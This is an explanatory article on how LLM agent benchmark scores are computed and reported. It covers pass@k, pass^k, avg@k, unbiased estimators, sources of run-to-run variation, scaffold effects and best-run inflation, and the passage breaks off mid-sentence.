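# Reporting the scores of LLM agents: pass@k, averaged runs and scaffold effects

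## What is being scored when an LLM agent takes a benchmark?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An LLM agent is a language model joined to software that carries out such actions and returns the results, so that the model can work through a long task in many small steps. This software, called the *scaffold*, consists of the prompts, the tools, the rules for what text the model receives, and the loop that connects them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds. Academic groups often write much smaller ones for their experiments.

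Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for success. The announced score is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented one of the best-known benchmarks, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real bug report or feature request, and professional developers screened the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it: many of the remaining hard tasks had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Academic work on repeated attempts still uses the benchmark.

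Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers keep revising it, so a score means little without the version number. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, version 3.0 opened with 74 harder ones, and version 4.0 dropped 8 tasks and repaired 19.

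### One attempt, step by step

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django, a Python web framework. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and a user wanted to be able to loop over those pages with Python's ordinary iteration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded how the open-weight model Qwen3-32B worked on this request in nano-agent, their own minimal scaffold.

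The scaffold first builds a prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call (here, a shell for running commands) and the text of the user's request. The container holds Django's code from before anyone fixed the issue. The model cannot see the tests that will grade the result.

The model then produces a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. The response starts with reasoning in plain English and ends with a tool call, a short structured passage containing a tool's name and arguments. Here, the call searches the Django source code.

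The scaffold then runs the command in the container and adds the output to the *context*, the whole text from which the model computes its next response. The model responds again, using the search results, and the cycle repeats through searching, reading and editing. In nano-agent the context only grows, but many production scaffolds shorten or summarise the older parts.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or when the attempt hits a limit on steps, time or tokens. The *checker* then applies the agent's changes to the codebase and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the original human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. The first group tests whether the issue is fixed, and the second tests whether the changes broke anything else. The 500 tasks come from a larger benchmark, *SWE-bench*, for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023)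 counted a median of 51 tests per task in the second group. Every test in both groups has to pass, and there is no partial credit.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put the same loop into a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, each turn goes as follows, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

```
context              =  C(state)
action               ~  model(context)
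(output, new state)  ~  U(state, action)
```

The scaffold supplies three procedures: C builds the context, U executes the action and updates the state, and a third ends the loop. Chance can enter at two points, when the model chooses an action and when the scaffold executes it.

### Attempts, runs and the trouble with "harness"

An *agent* is one model in one scaffold with fixed settings, so Qwen3-32B in nano-agent and Qwen3-32B in another scaffold are two agents. An *attempt* is one try by an agent at one task. A *run* is one attempt at every task of a benchmark, and a *rerun* is another run with nothing changed. The *evaluation setup* is everything around the agent during the test: the containers, the time and step limits, the network access and the checker.

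Papers use these terms inconsistently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial", while Bjarnason and colleagues use "run" both for a single attempt and for a pass over all 500 tasks. "Harness" causes more confusion because it can mean either the scaffold or the evaluation setup. Wang and colleagues use it as a synonym for "scaffold", while OpenAI used "evaluation harness" for the software that runs and grades SWE-bench solutions in containers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "agent harness (or scaffold)" from the "evaluation harness", but Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* uses "scaffold" for the system that runs the test and "harness" for the agent's own software. Readers therefore need to check the rest of a paper to see what a sentence such as "we kept the harness fixed" means.

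### Why each task has a probability of success

On the Paginator task, Bjarnason and colleagues compared two attempts by the same agent with identical settings. The first 93 tokens were the same. At the 94th, the first attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". Different tool calls followed this small difference in wording. In the first attempt, the model guessed a file path and searched only that file. In the second, it searched the whole directory and saw more of the code. The second attempt passed, but the first failed because it put the new method in the wrong place and broke the Python syntax.

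So this agent's ability to solve the Paginator task is a probability *p* that an attempt succeeds, not a yes or no. We can think of *p* as the share of successes over a very large number of attempts under the same conditions. A single pass or fail gives little information about *p*, just as one toss of a bent coin gives little information about its bias.

Different tasks have different values of *p*. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. If those two tasks were the entire benchmark, the agent's expected score would be 70%, but a single run could only score 100% (with probability 0.45), 50% (0.5) or 0% (0.05). In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, much of this variation cancels out, but enough remains to shift a score by a few points.

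*p* depends on the checker as well as the agent's skill. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails, so *p* is close to zero for an agent that has never seen the original solution. Exposure in training raises *p*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it drew on Django's release notes for the missing detail.

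Developers try to raise these probabilities by training a model further. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to reproduce worked examples. Jimenez and colleagues trained their SWE-Llama models this way on about 10,000 GitHub issues paired with human fixes. Reinforcement learning has the model make its own attempts and adjusts the weights to favour the kind of output that received good grades. DeepSWE-preview, which Bjarnason and colleagues also tested, was trained from Qwen3-32B this way.

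### Where the chance comes from

The obvious source of variation between attempts is sampling. The serving software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how far the draw may stray from the most probable token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Attempts can still differ at temperature 0, as the two at the Paginator task did, although greedy decoding in theory removes all randomness from the model's side. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0.

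Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same question because computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The discrepancy is usually harmless, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding then picks different words, and everything after them can differ.

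Yuan and colleagues also ran models under 12 hardware configurations, varying the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many requests the hardware processes together). The accuracy of a small reasoning model on competition mathematics, using greedy decoding and a common 16-bit number format, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The test was small and involved single answers to maths problems, so the 9-point figure does not carry over to agents, but hardware configuration can change their scores through the same mechanism.

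Sources disagree about what changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this less weight and, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, attributes the changes mainly to server load, because batch size varies with traffic and the order of the additions varies with batch size. If so, other customers' requests can alter the output that an evaluator gets from a commercial model. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the lab's method makes results independent of batch size but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and outputs still differ between GPU architectures.

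Timing can affect scores because evaluation setups impose deadlines. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) stopped each query after 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. They also list rate limits, retry rules and unstable responses from outside services among the sources of variation. Anthropic has observed anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly under heavy traffic, but it has not measured this.

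The container can fail too. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with each task's recommended memory as a hard ceiling, a momentary spike in memory use was enough to kill a container, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors, against 0.5% with no ceiling. Although a spike is bad luck, the ceiling is a fixed condition of the test and changes *p* itself. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Under a tight limit, memory runs out during installation, before the model writes any of the solution, but under a generous limit the installation succeeds. The overall score rose by 6 points between the strictest and the most generous settings, with the model and the scaffold unchanged. The success probability therefore depends on the evaluation setup as well as the agent and the task.

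Checkers that run ordinary software tests add little randomness of their own, because the tests mostly return the same result for the same code. When another language model does the grading, as in Mustahsan and colleagues' experiments, the grade can vary as well.

### Three choices behind a score of 52%

If a developer announces that a new model "scores 52%" on SWE-bench Verified, the agent may have made one, five or 64 attempts at each task. Bjarnason and colleagues say that a single attempt is standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, but the published command for running Terminal-Bench 4.1 sets five attempts per task.

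When an agent attempts each task several times, the score depends on how the attempts are combined. The 52% could be the average share of attempts that passed, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the share solved every time, and these figures can differ widely for the same agent. It could also come from a system that makes several attempts and submits only one, chosen by some rule. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard ranks systems that make multiple attempts alongside simple agent loops, and its maintainers keep a separate "Bash Only" list for comparing the models themselves.

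The scaffold is also being scored, though a phrase like "the model scores" omits it. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 has 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, each with a margin of about 2 points. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists results by combination of model and scaffold for this reason. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade belong to different agents, even where the model is the same.

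## What do pass@k, averaged scores and pass^k measure?

Suppose an agent succeeds on task *i* of a benchmark with probability *p_i* each time it tries. Three common metrics turn the list of these probabilities into one score:

```
pass@1  =  average over tasks of   p_i
pass@k  =  average over tasks of   1 − (1 − p_i)^k
pass^k  =  average over tasks of   p_i^k
```

pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For pass@k, the agent makes k independent attempts at each task. They all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, pair pass@k with the question of whether retries can rescue a task, and pass^k with the question of whether success is consistently reproducible.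 When k is 1, all three formulas give the same number.

Real probabilities show how far the metrics can part. In Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI researchers introduced the code-writing model Codex and gave its success probabilities on three short Python problems. Codex wrote each program in one go, without an agent loop, but the arithmetic is the same for agents:

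| Problem | Success probability | At least one of 5 succeeds | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | 100.0% | 59.0% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| Decode a string whose letters were rotated in groups of three | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **35.8%** | **54.4%** | **19.7%** |

On these three problems, the same model has a pass@1 of 35.8%, a pass@5 of 54.4% and a pass^5 of 19.7%. Most of the difference between pass@1 and pass@5 comes from the middle problem, which Codex usually gets wrong but will probably get right at least once in five tries.

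### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical agents attempt a benchmark of ten tasks. Agent A solves each task half the time, while Agent B always solves five tasks and never solves the other five.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. If A attempts a task five times, the probability that all five attempts fail is 0.5^5, or 3.1%, and the probability that all five succeed is the same. Repeating a task doesn't change B's result. Both agents average 50%, so the average doesn't show this difference, which someone choosing between them would want to know.

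These two agents are the extremes among agents that average 50%, whose pass@5 always lies between 50% and 96.9% and whose pass^5 lies between 3.1% and 50%. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so moving the tasks' probabilities apart while keeping their average fixed can only lower pass@k. B's probabilities are as far apart as they can be, so its pass@k is the lowest possible. The curve p^k bends the other way, so spreading the probabilities raises pass^k.

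Readers therefore can't calculate pass@k or pass^k from a reported average. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold. If every task had a 0.344 probability of success, the formulas would give a pass@5 of 87.9% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The actual figures, calculated task by task, were 52.9% and 15.5%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that evaluators have to compute the metric for each task before averaging.

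### Where the metrics came from

Writers usually trace pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), although the name does not appear there. The system in that paper translated pseudocode into C++ programs. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line, and a search procedure assembled them into programs, starting with the most probable combination. In each of up to B trials, the system could compile one program and run it on a few public tests. It could submit only one program, which was also run on hidden tests. Kulal and colleagues called the share of accepted programs the "success rate at B". It rose from about 25% for the most probable translation alone to 44.7% with 100 trials.

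Two years later, Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to this work and gave a simpler description, in which a model generates k programs for each problem and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the tests. Their model, Codex, produced independent samples, whereas each trial in the 2019 system's search depended on what had already failed. The 2019 system also had to choose one program before the hidden tests ran, while pass@k avoids this choice by running the grading tests on all k programs. Chen and colleagues applied the metric to HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and the metric became standard for code generation.

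pass^k came out of customer service. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), *τ-bench*, researchers at the company Sierra tested agents that handle shop orders and flight bookings. A second language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, looks things up in a database and changes records under a written company policy. It succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the required information. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k fits work in which repeated tries help to discover a solution and tests can confirm it. A customer with a cancelled flight needs the agent to get it right every time, so they proposed counting only the cases in which all k attempts succeed. GPT-4o, their best model, succeeded in more than 60% of single attempts on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

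In the τ-bench tests, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1. The customer's hidden instructions stayed the same across attempts, but the wording of the conversation changed. So pass^k on τ-bench largely reflects how well an agent handles different phrasings of the same request, unlike pass^k on a coding benchmark, where the task text is fixed.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

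The true probabilities are unknown, so an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and counts the c successes. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly k attempts and see whether any passed. This estimate is correct on average, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is wrong to call it biased. But it is noisy, because each task scores either 0 or 1 and another k attempts could easily flip the result.

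Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by making more than k attempts and using every possible group of k among them. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, k) groups of k attempts, and C(n−c, k) of these groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate:

```
estimate of pass@k for one task  =  1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
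```

If an agent makes 10 attempts and k is 5, the attempts form 252 possible groups of five. If 3 attempts succeed, the 7 failures form 21 groups with no success. The other 231 groups contain at least one success, so the pass@5 estimate is 231/252, or about 0.917. If there are fewer than k failures, every group must contain a success and the estimate is 1.

With 200 attempts and k = 100, the number of groups has 59 digits, which is awkward for a computer to handle, so evaluation software multiplies small fractions instead. In the example, the share of groups without a success is (1 − 5/8) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 1/12, the same as 21/252.

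#### Why the formula is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased, as this one is, if its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true value. The attempts are independent, so any group of k attempts chosen before they are run has probability (1 − p)^k of all failing. The formula averages over all such groups, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the groups overlap. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore (1 − p)^k, and the expected estimate is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the definition of pass@k for that task.

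Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure groups is

```
  sum over c of   C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1−p)^(n−c)

= (1−p)^k  ×  sum over c of   C(n−k, c) × p^c × (1−p)^(n−k−c)

= (1−p)^k
```

The second line uses the identity C(n, c) × C(n−c, k) = C(n, k) × C(n−k, c). The remaining terms are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they sum to 1.

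#### Why the obvious shortcut is biased

A tempting alternative is to estimate *p* by c/n and put that into the definition. Three successes in ten give 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, well below 0.917. This may look like a point in the shortcut's favour, because 0.832 is exactly the right answer if *p* really is 0.3. But an agent with *p* = 0.3 does not get 3 successes in every set of 10 attempts. It may get 1 or 5, and an estimator has to be right on average over all these outcomes:

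| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this if p = 0.3 | Counting groups | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| **Average, weighted by chance** | | **0.832** | **0.760** |

Counting groups gives the true value of 0.832 on average. The shortcut averages 0.760, about 7 points too low. It is correct when c is 3, but an unlucky set of attempts lowers its estimate much more than a lucky set raises it, because the curve flattens as c increases.

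The shortcut amounts to drawing five attempts from the pool of ten and putting each one back after drawing it. It can therefore draw the same failed attempt twice, in place of another attempt that might have succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that a small underestimate remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the underestimate shrinks as n grows, an agent can appear to improve just because the evaluator ran more attempts.

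#### What n has to be

Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts per problem and reported k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the estimator's worst-case noise and concludes that n between 2k and 4k is enough for a stable estimate on the benchmarks it uses. The evaluation tool documented in AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios* forces n to equal k, so the formula only checks whether any of the k attempts passed and loses the benefit of extra attempts.

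The attempts also have to be independent tries at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases run on a single program, because the result then describes the tests. An agent that reads its failed test results before trying again isn't making independent attempts either, so its success rate after k tries isn't pass@k.

The counting formula cannot be used when k is larger than n. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task generally cannot determine pass@k for k above n by any method, however many tasks there are. For example, suppose agents A and B each had an endless supply of tasks like the original ten and tried each task once. Both would succeed on half of them in no visible pattern, so their records would look alike, although A's pass@5 is 96.9% and B's is 50%. A second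 attempt at each task would start to separate them, since B would repeat its first result every time.

To estimate scores for k larger than n, an evaluator has to assume something about how the success probabilities vary between tasks. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted a flexible family of curves (mixtures of Beta distributions) to 10 attempts per task and used it to predict pass^60. Their predictions were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 points for the shortcut. The data were single answers to mathematics and science questions, so this accuracy may not carry over to agents. They still recommend the counting formula when there are at least k attempts per task.

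### The matching estimate for pass^k

For pass^k, the evaluator counts the groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

```
estimate of pass^k for one task  =  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Yao and colleagues give this formula alongside the one for pass@k. The pass^k estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimate, with successes and failures exchanged. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 0 because no group of five attempts can contain only successes.

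The pass^k estimate for a single task can be misleading. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents on simulated users, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains only successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, while the estimated pass@8 is 100%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The formula gives 2.2% for 8 successes, 20% for 9 and 100% for 10, and these estimates average 16.8% only over many repetitions of the ten trials. The estimate becomes informative when an evaluator averages it over many tasks.

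Pass^k also has a common shortcut, (c/n)^k, which is biased in the opposite direction from the one for pass@k. Tironi and colleagues point out that it makes pass^k too high on average. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) and the online explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) both present the shortcut as the definition of pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks called Thinkingbox, uses it for the reported averages but also cites the unbiased formula from τ-bench.

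The choice of formula makes little difference when n is much larger than k. With 70 successes in 100 attempts, pass^3 is 34.3% by the shortcut and 33.9% by counting groups. Thinkingbox has 20 attempts per task. If an agent solved a task in 14 of them, its pass^5 on that task is 16.8% by the shortcut and 12.9% by counting. With 19 successes and one failure, pass^20 is 35.8% by the shortcut and 0 by counting. Readers comparing pass^k figures from two papers have to check which formula each one used.

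### avg@k and the two meanings of "pass@1"

The metric avg@k is the share of an agent's k attempts at each task that succeed, averaged over tasks. Each attempt at task *i* succeeds with probability p_i, so the expected share for that task is p_i for any k. Despite its similar name to pass@k, avg@k therefore estimates pass@1 for every k.

A larger k makes avg@k less variable but doesn't change its expected value. For a single task, the variance of the share of successful attempts is p(1 − p)/k, so the standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√k. When p is 0.5, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points with one attempt, 25 with four and 12.5 with sixteen. Agent A's expected avg@64 is 50%, the same as its expected avg@1, while its pass@64 is practically 100%. A table that lists one model's avg@64 beside another's pass@64 therefore compares different quantities.

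Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue for ranking models by averages. They use a Bayesian estimate that treats every success probability as equally likely beforehand, which gives (c + 1)/(n + 2) for each task. When all the models have made the same number of attempts, this estimate ranks them exactly as the plain average does. They also measured how many attempts it takes for a ranking of eleven models on competition mathematics to stop changing. On the problem set HMMT'25, the average needed about 44 attempts and pass@k about 70; on BrUMO'25, the figures were 27 and 49. The comparison favours the average, though, because both methods were judged against the ranking by avg@80. As A and B show, pass@k can rank two models differently from the average and still rank them correctly on the quantity it measures.

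"pass@1" causes its own confusion, because researchers use the name for two things:

- the share of tasks solved in a single run
- the mean of that share over several runs

A single run and the mean of several runs have the same expected value, so either can be called pass@1, but the mean varies less. With k = 1 the counting formula reduces to c/n, so the "unbiased pass@1" from 200 attempts is the same as avg@200. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely report how many runs a pass@1 score is based on. The number can vary even within one paper. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the pass@1 scores in the paper on the code model StarCoder came from 200 samples per problem for open-source models and 20 for models behind an API. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses "pass^1" for the mean of three runs in its main results and for a single run in a side experiment, but it states the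 number of runs in each case.

### Systems that submit one answer

An agent that makes 100 attempts at a task and hands them all to its user helps only if the user can tell which one works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system in which an "oracle" that knows the tests picks the best of the k samples, but real systems need another way to pick.

One is *best-of-k*, in which a selection rule chooses one of the k attempts to submit and the checker grades only that attempt. The rule might run the project's existing tests or use a second model to judge the attempts. The 2019 C++ system was scored this way, with public tests for selection and hidden tests for grading. A best-of-k score can't exceed the share of tasks with at least one success among the k attempts, because the rule can only choose from those attempts. If the rule chooses at random, the expected score is pass@1.

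A better rule captures more of the range between these two. Chen and colleagues tried one on Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample. With 100 samples, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token gave a score of 44.5%, a gain of about 7 of the possible 40 points. Using the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average sometimes did slightly worse than picking at random.

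With *majority voting*, the system submits the most common final answer among its k attempts, so it needs no judge. This works for tasks with short answers, such as a number. Two correct fixes for the same bug will rarely match character for character, so voting on code also requires a way to group equivalent programs.

AISBench's cons@k metric, which is close to majority voting, is the share of tasks on which more than half of the k attempts are correct. Its documentation gives an example with three attempts at each of four problems, which have 2, 2, 1 and 0 correct answers. pass@3 is 75%, because three of the four problems have at least one correct answer. avg@3 is 41.7%, because 5 of the 12 answers are correct, and cons@3 is 50%, because two problems have more than half of their answers correct. An actual vote can score higher than cons@k, since a correct answer may win with less than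 half of the votes if the wrong answers all differ.

Voting strengthens an agent's existing tendency to be right or wrong. If each of five attempts is right with probability 0.6, the correct answer has a majority 68% of the time. With probability 0.4 this falls to 32%, so voting can lower a score when the wrong attempts tend to agree with each other. Agent A is right with probability 0.5 on each attempt, so a majority of five is also correct only half the time, even though its pass@5 is 96.9%. An agent with a high pass@k may therefore still need a good checker to pick out its correct attempts.

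### Which users each metric suits

pass@k suits users who can recognise a success cheaply and lose little from a failure. A programmer with a thorough test suite can let an agent try a repair ten times and keep the version that passes, and a mathematician with a proof checker can do the same with proofs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* adds brainstorming, where a person looks through several outputs and keeps the best. In all these cases the user also pays for the k attempts, and a pass@k score does not include that cost.

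Most people give an agent a task once and use the result, so the relevant score for them is pass@1, estimated from as many runs as is practical. If the product itself makes several attempts and chooses between them, its best-of-k or majority-vote score is relevant instead.

pass^k suits people who want to leave an agent unattended on work that recurs, such as the refunds and rebookings of τ-bench, where a mistake may reach the customer before anyone notices. It measures consistency on the *same* task, which several explanations blur. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* takes an agent with a 70% success rate and concludes that it has a 34.3% chance of handling three consecutive rebooking requests. That is correct if the three requests are equally difficult, but real customers bring different problems. Agent B has a pass^5 of 50%, yet if five customers each bring one of the ten tasks at random, the chance that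 B serves all five well is 0.5^5, only 3.1%. For Agent A it is also 3.1%. The chance of getting through a mixed queue without a mistake depends on the average success rate, and the two agents have the same average. Where they differ is in what the company can do about it: with B, it can find out which five kinds of request always fail and send those to a person.

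## Why does the score change with the number of attempts?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified with the R2E-Gym scaffold, and any of three scores from those runs could be reported as the headline result. The average run solved 34.4% of the tasks, the best run solved 37.0%, and the pass@5 score is 52.9%.

A developer could describe an averaged score, a best-run score or pass@k as the result of "several attempts", but extra attempts affect each one differently. Averaging more runs makes the score less noisy without changing its expected value. Publishing the best run raises the expected score through luck, by an amount that grows with the number of runs. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it measures a different ability and rises with k even when luck plays no part. It also rises much further than the best-run score, because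 it picks the best attempt separately for every task, while the best run is a single pass over all 500 tasks.

### How much the best of ten runs inflates a score

Suppose an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The best of ten runs falls below a given score only if all ten runs do. If one run falls below that score with probability F, all ten do with probability F^10, which equals one half when F is 0.933. In a bell curve, 93.3% of scores fall below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so half the time the best run beats the mean by 2.25 points or more. On average it beats the mean by slightly more, 1.54 standard deviations or 2.3 points, because the best run is occasionally far ahead.

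| Runs made, best one published | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation in points | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The measured runs roughly match the expected values. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym had a mean of 23.9% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so its best run should have been about 2.2 points above the mean. Its best run scored 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so its best run should have been 1.5 points above its mean, but it was 1.0 point above.

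An inflation of 2.3 points is as large as many of the improvements reported in papers. If two laboratories test the same agent, and one publishes its only run while the other publishes the best of ten, the second will report the higher score with probability 10/11, ignoring ties, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. The same inflation occurs when a developer tries ten prompts that make no real difference and reports the best score.

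### Measured gains from five attempts

Bjarnason and colleagues plotted pass@k and pass^k for two agents:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Devstral-2 is a much larger model than DeepSWE-preview and uses a different scaffold, so the table compares agents rather than models alone. DeepSWE-preview gains 18.5 points from pass@1 to pass@5, and Devstral-2 gains 12.7. Bjarnason and colleagues take Devstral-2's narrower gaps as a sign that stronger models solve tasks more consistently.

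It is doubtful that the pass@5 gains reflect a difference in consistency, because Devstral-2 starts at 63.5% and has less room to rise. If all tasks were equally hard for a given agent, five attempts would raise Devstral-2's score by 35.9 points and DeepSWE-preview's by 53.5. Each agent gained about 35% of its maximum. The difference in consistency does show up in pass^5, where Devstral-2's score fell by 27% of the largest possible drop and DeepSWE-preview's by 56%.

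Retries can help a lot even with greedy decoding. The largest gain in the experiment was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

Repeated attempts also help on longer office work. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in real business software, such as approving an expense claim in one application and recording the payment in another. Four recent models gained roughly 8 points between one attempt and three, some much more than others. The benchmark gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches, and its "pass@3" differs from the usual pass@k because it is the average of the best partial score in three attempts. No model in the main test fully completed more than 3.8% of the tasks.

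### Why the curve rises quickly and then slowly

A benchmark's pass@k curve is the average of the curves for its tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) illustrates this with a benchmark of two problems. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k to that task's curve, which is the probability that it is the first attempt to succeed. With p = 0.5, the first attempt adds 50 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.1. With p = 0.01, the first attempt adds 1 point and the hundredth still adds 0.37. The benchmark's curve therefore rises steeply at first because of the easy tasks, then keeps rising slowly because of the hard ones.

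Pass@k rises more slowly with k when more tasks have a success probability close to zero. Agent A from the previous section, which succeeds half the time on every task, leaves 0.5^k of the tasks unsolved after k attempts. An agent whose success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1 also has a pass@1 of 50%, but it leaves 1/(k + 1) of the tasks unsolved, which is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range. After nine attempts, Agent A has 0.2% of the tasks left and the other agent has 10%.

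Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew wide attention to how long scores can keep rising with more attempts. They gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an open-source scaffold called Moatless Tools. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, but the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none in 10,000 attempts.

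For most models and benchmarks, the curves roughly followed a power law:

```
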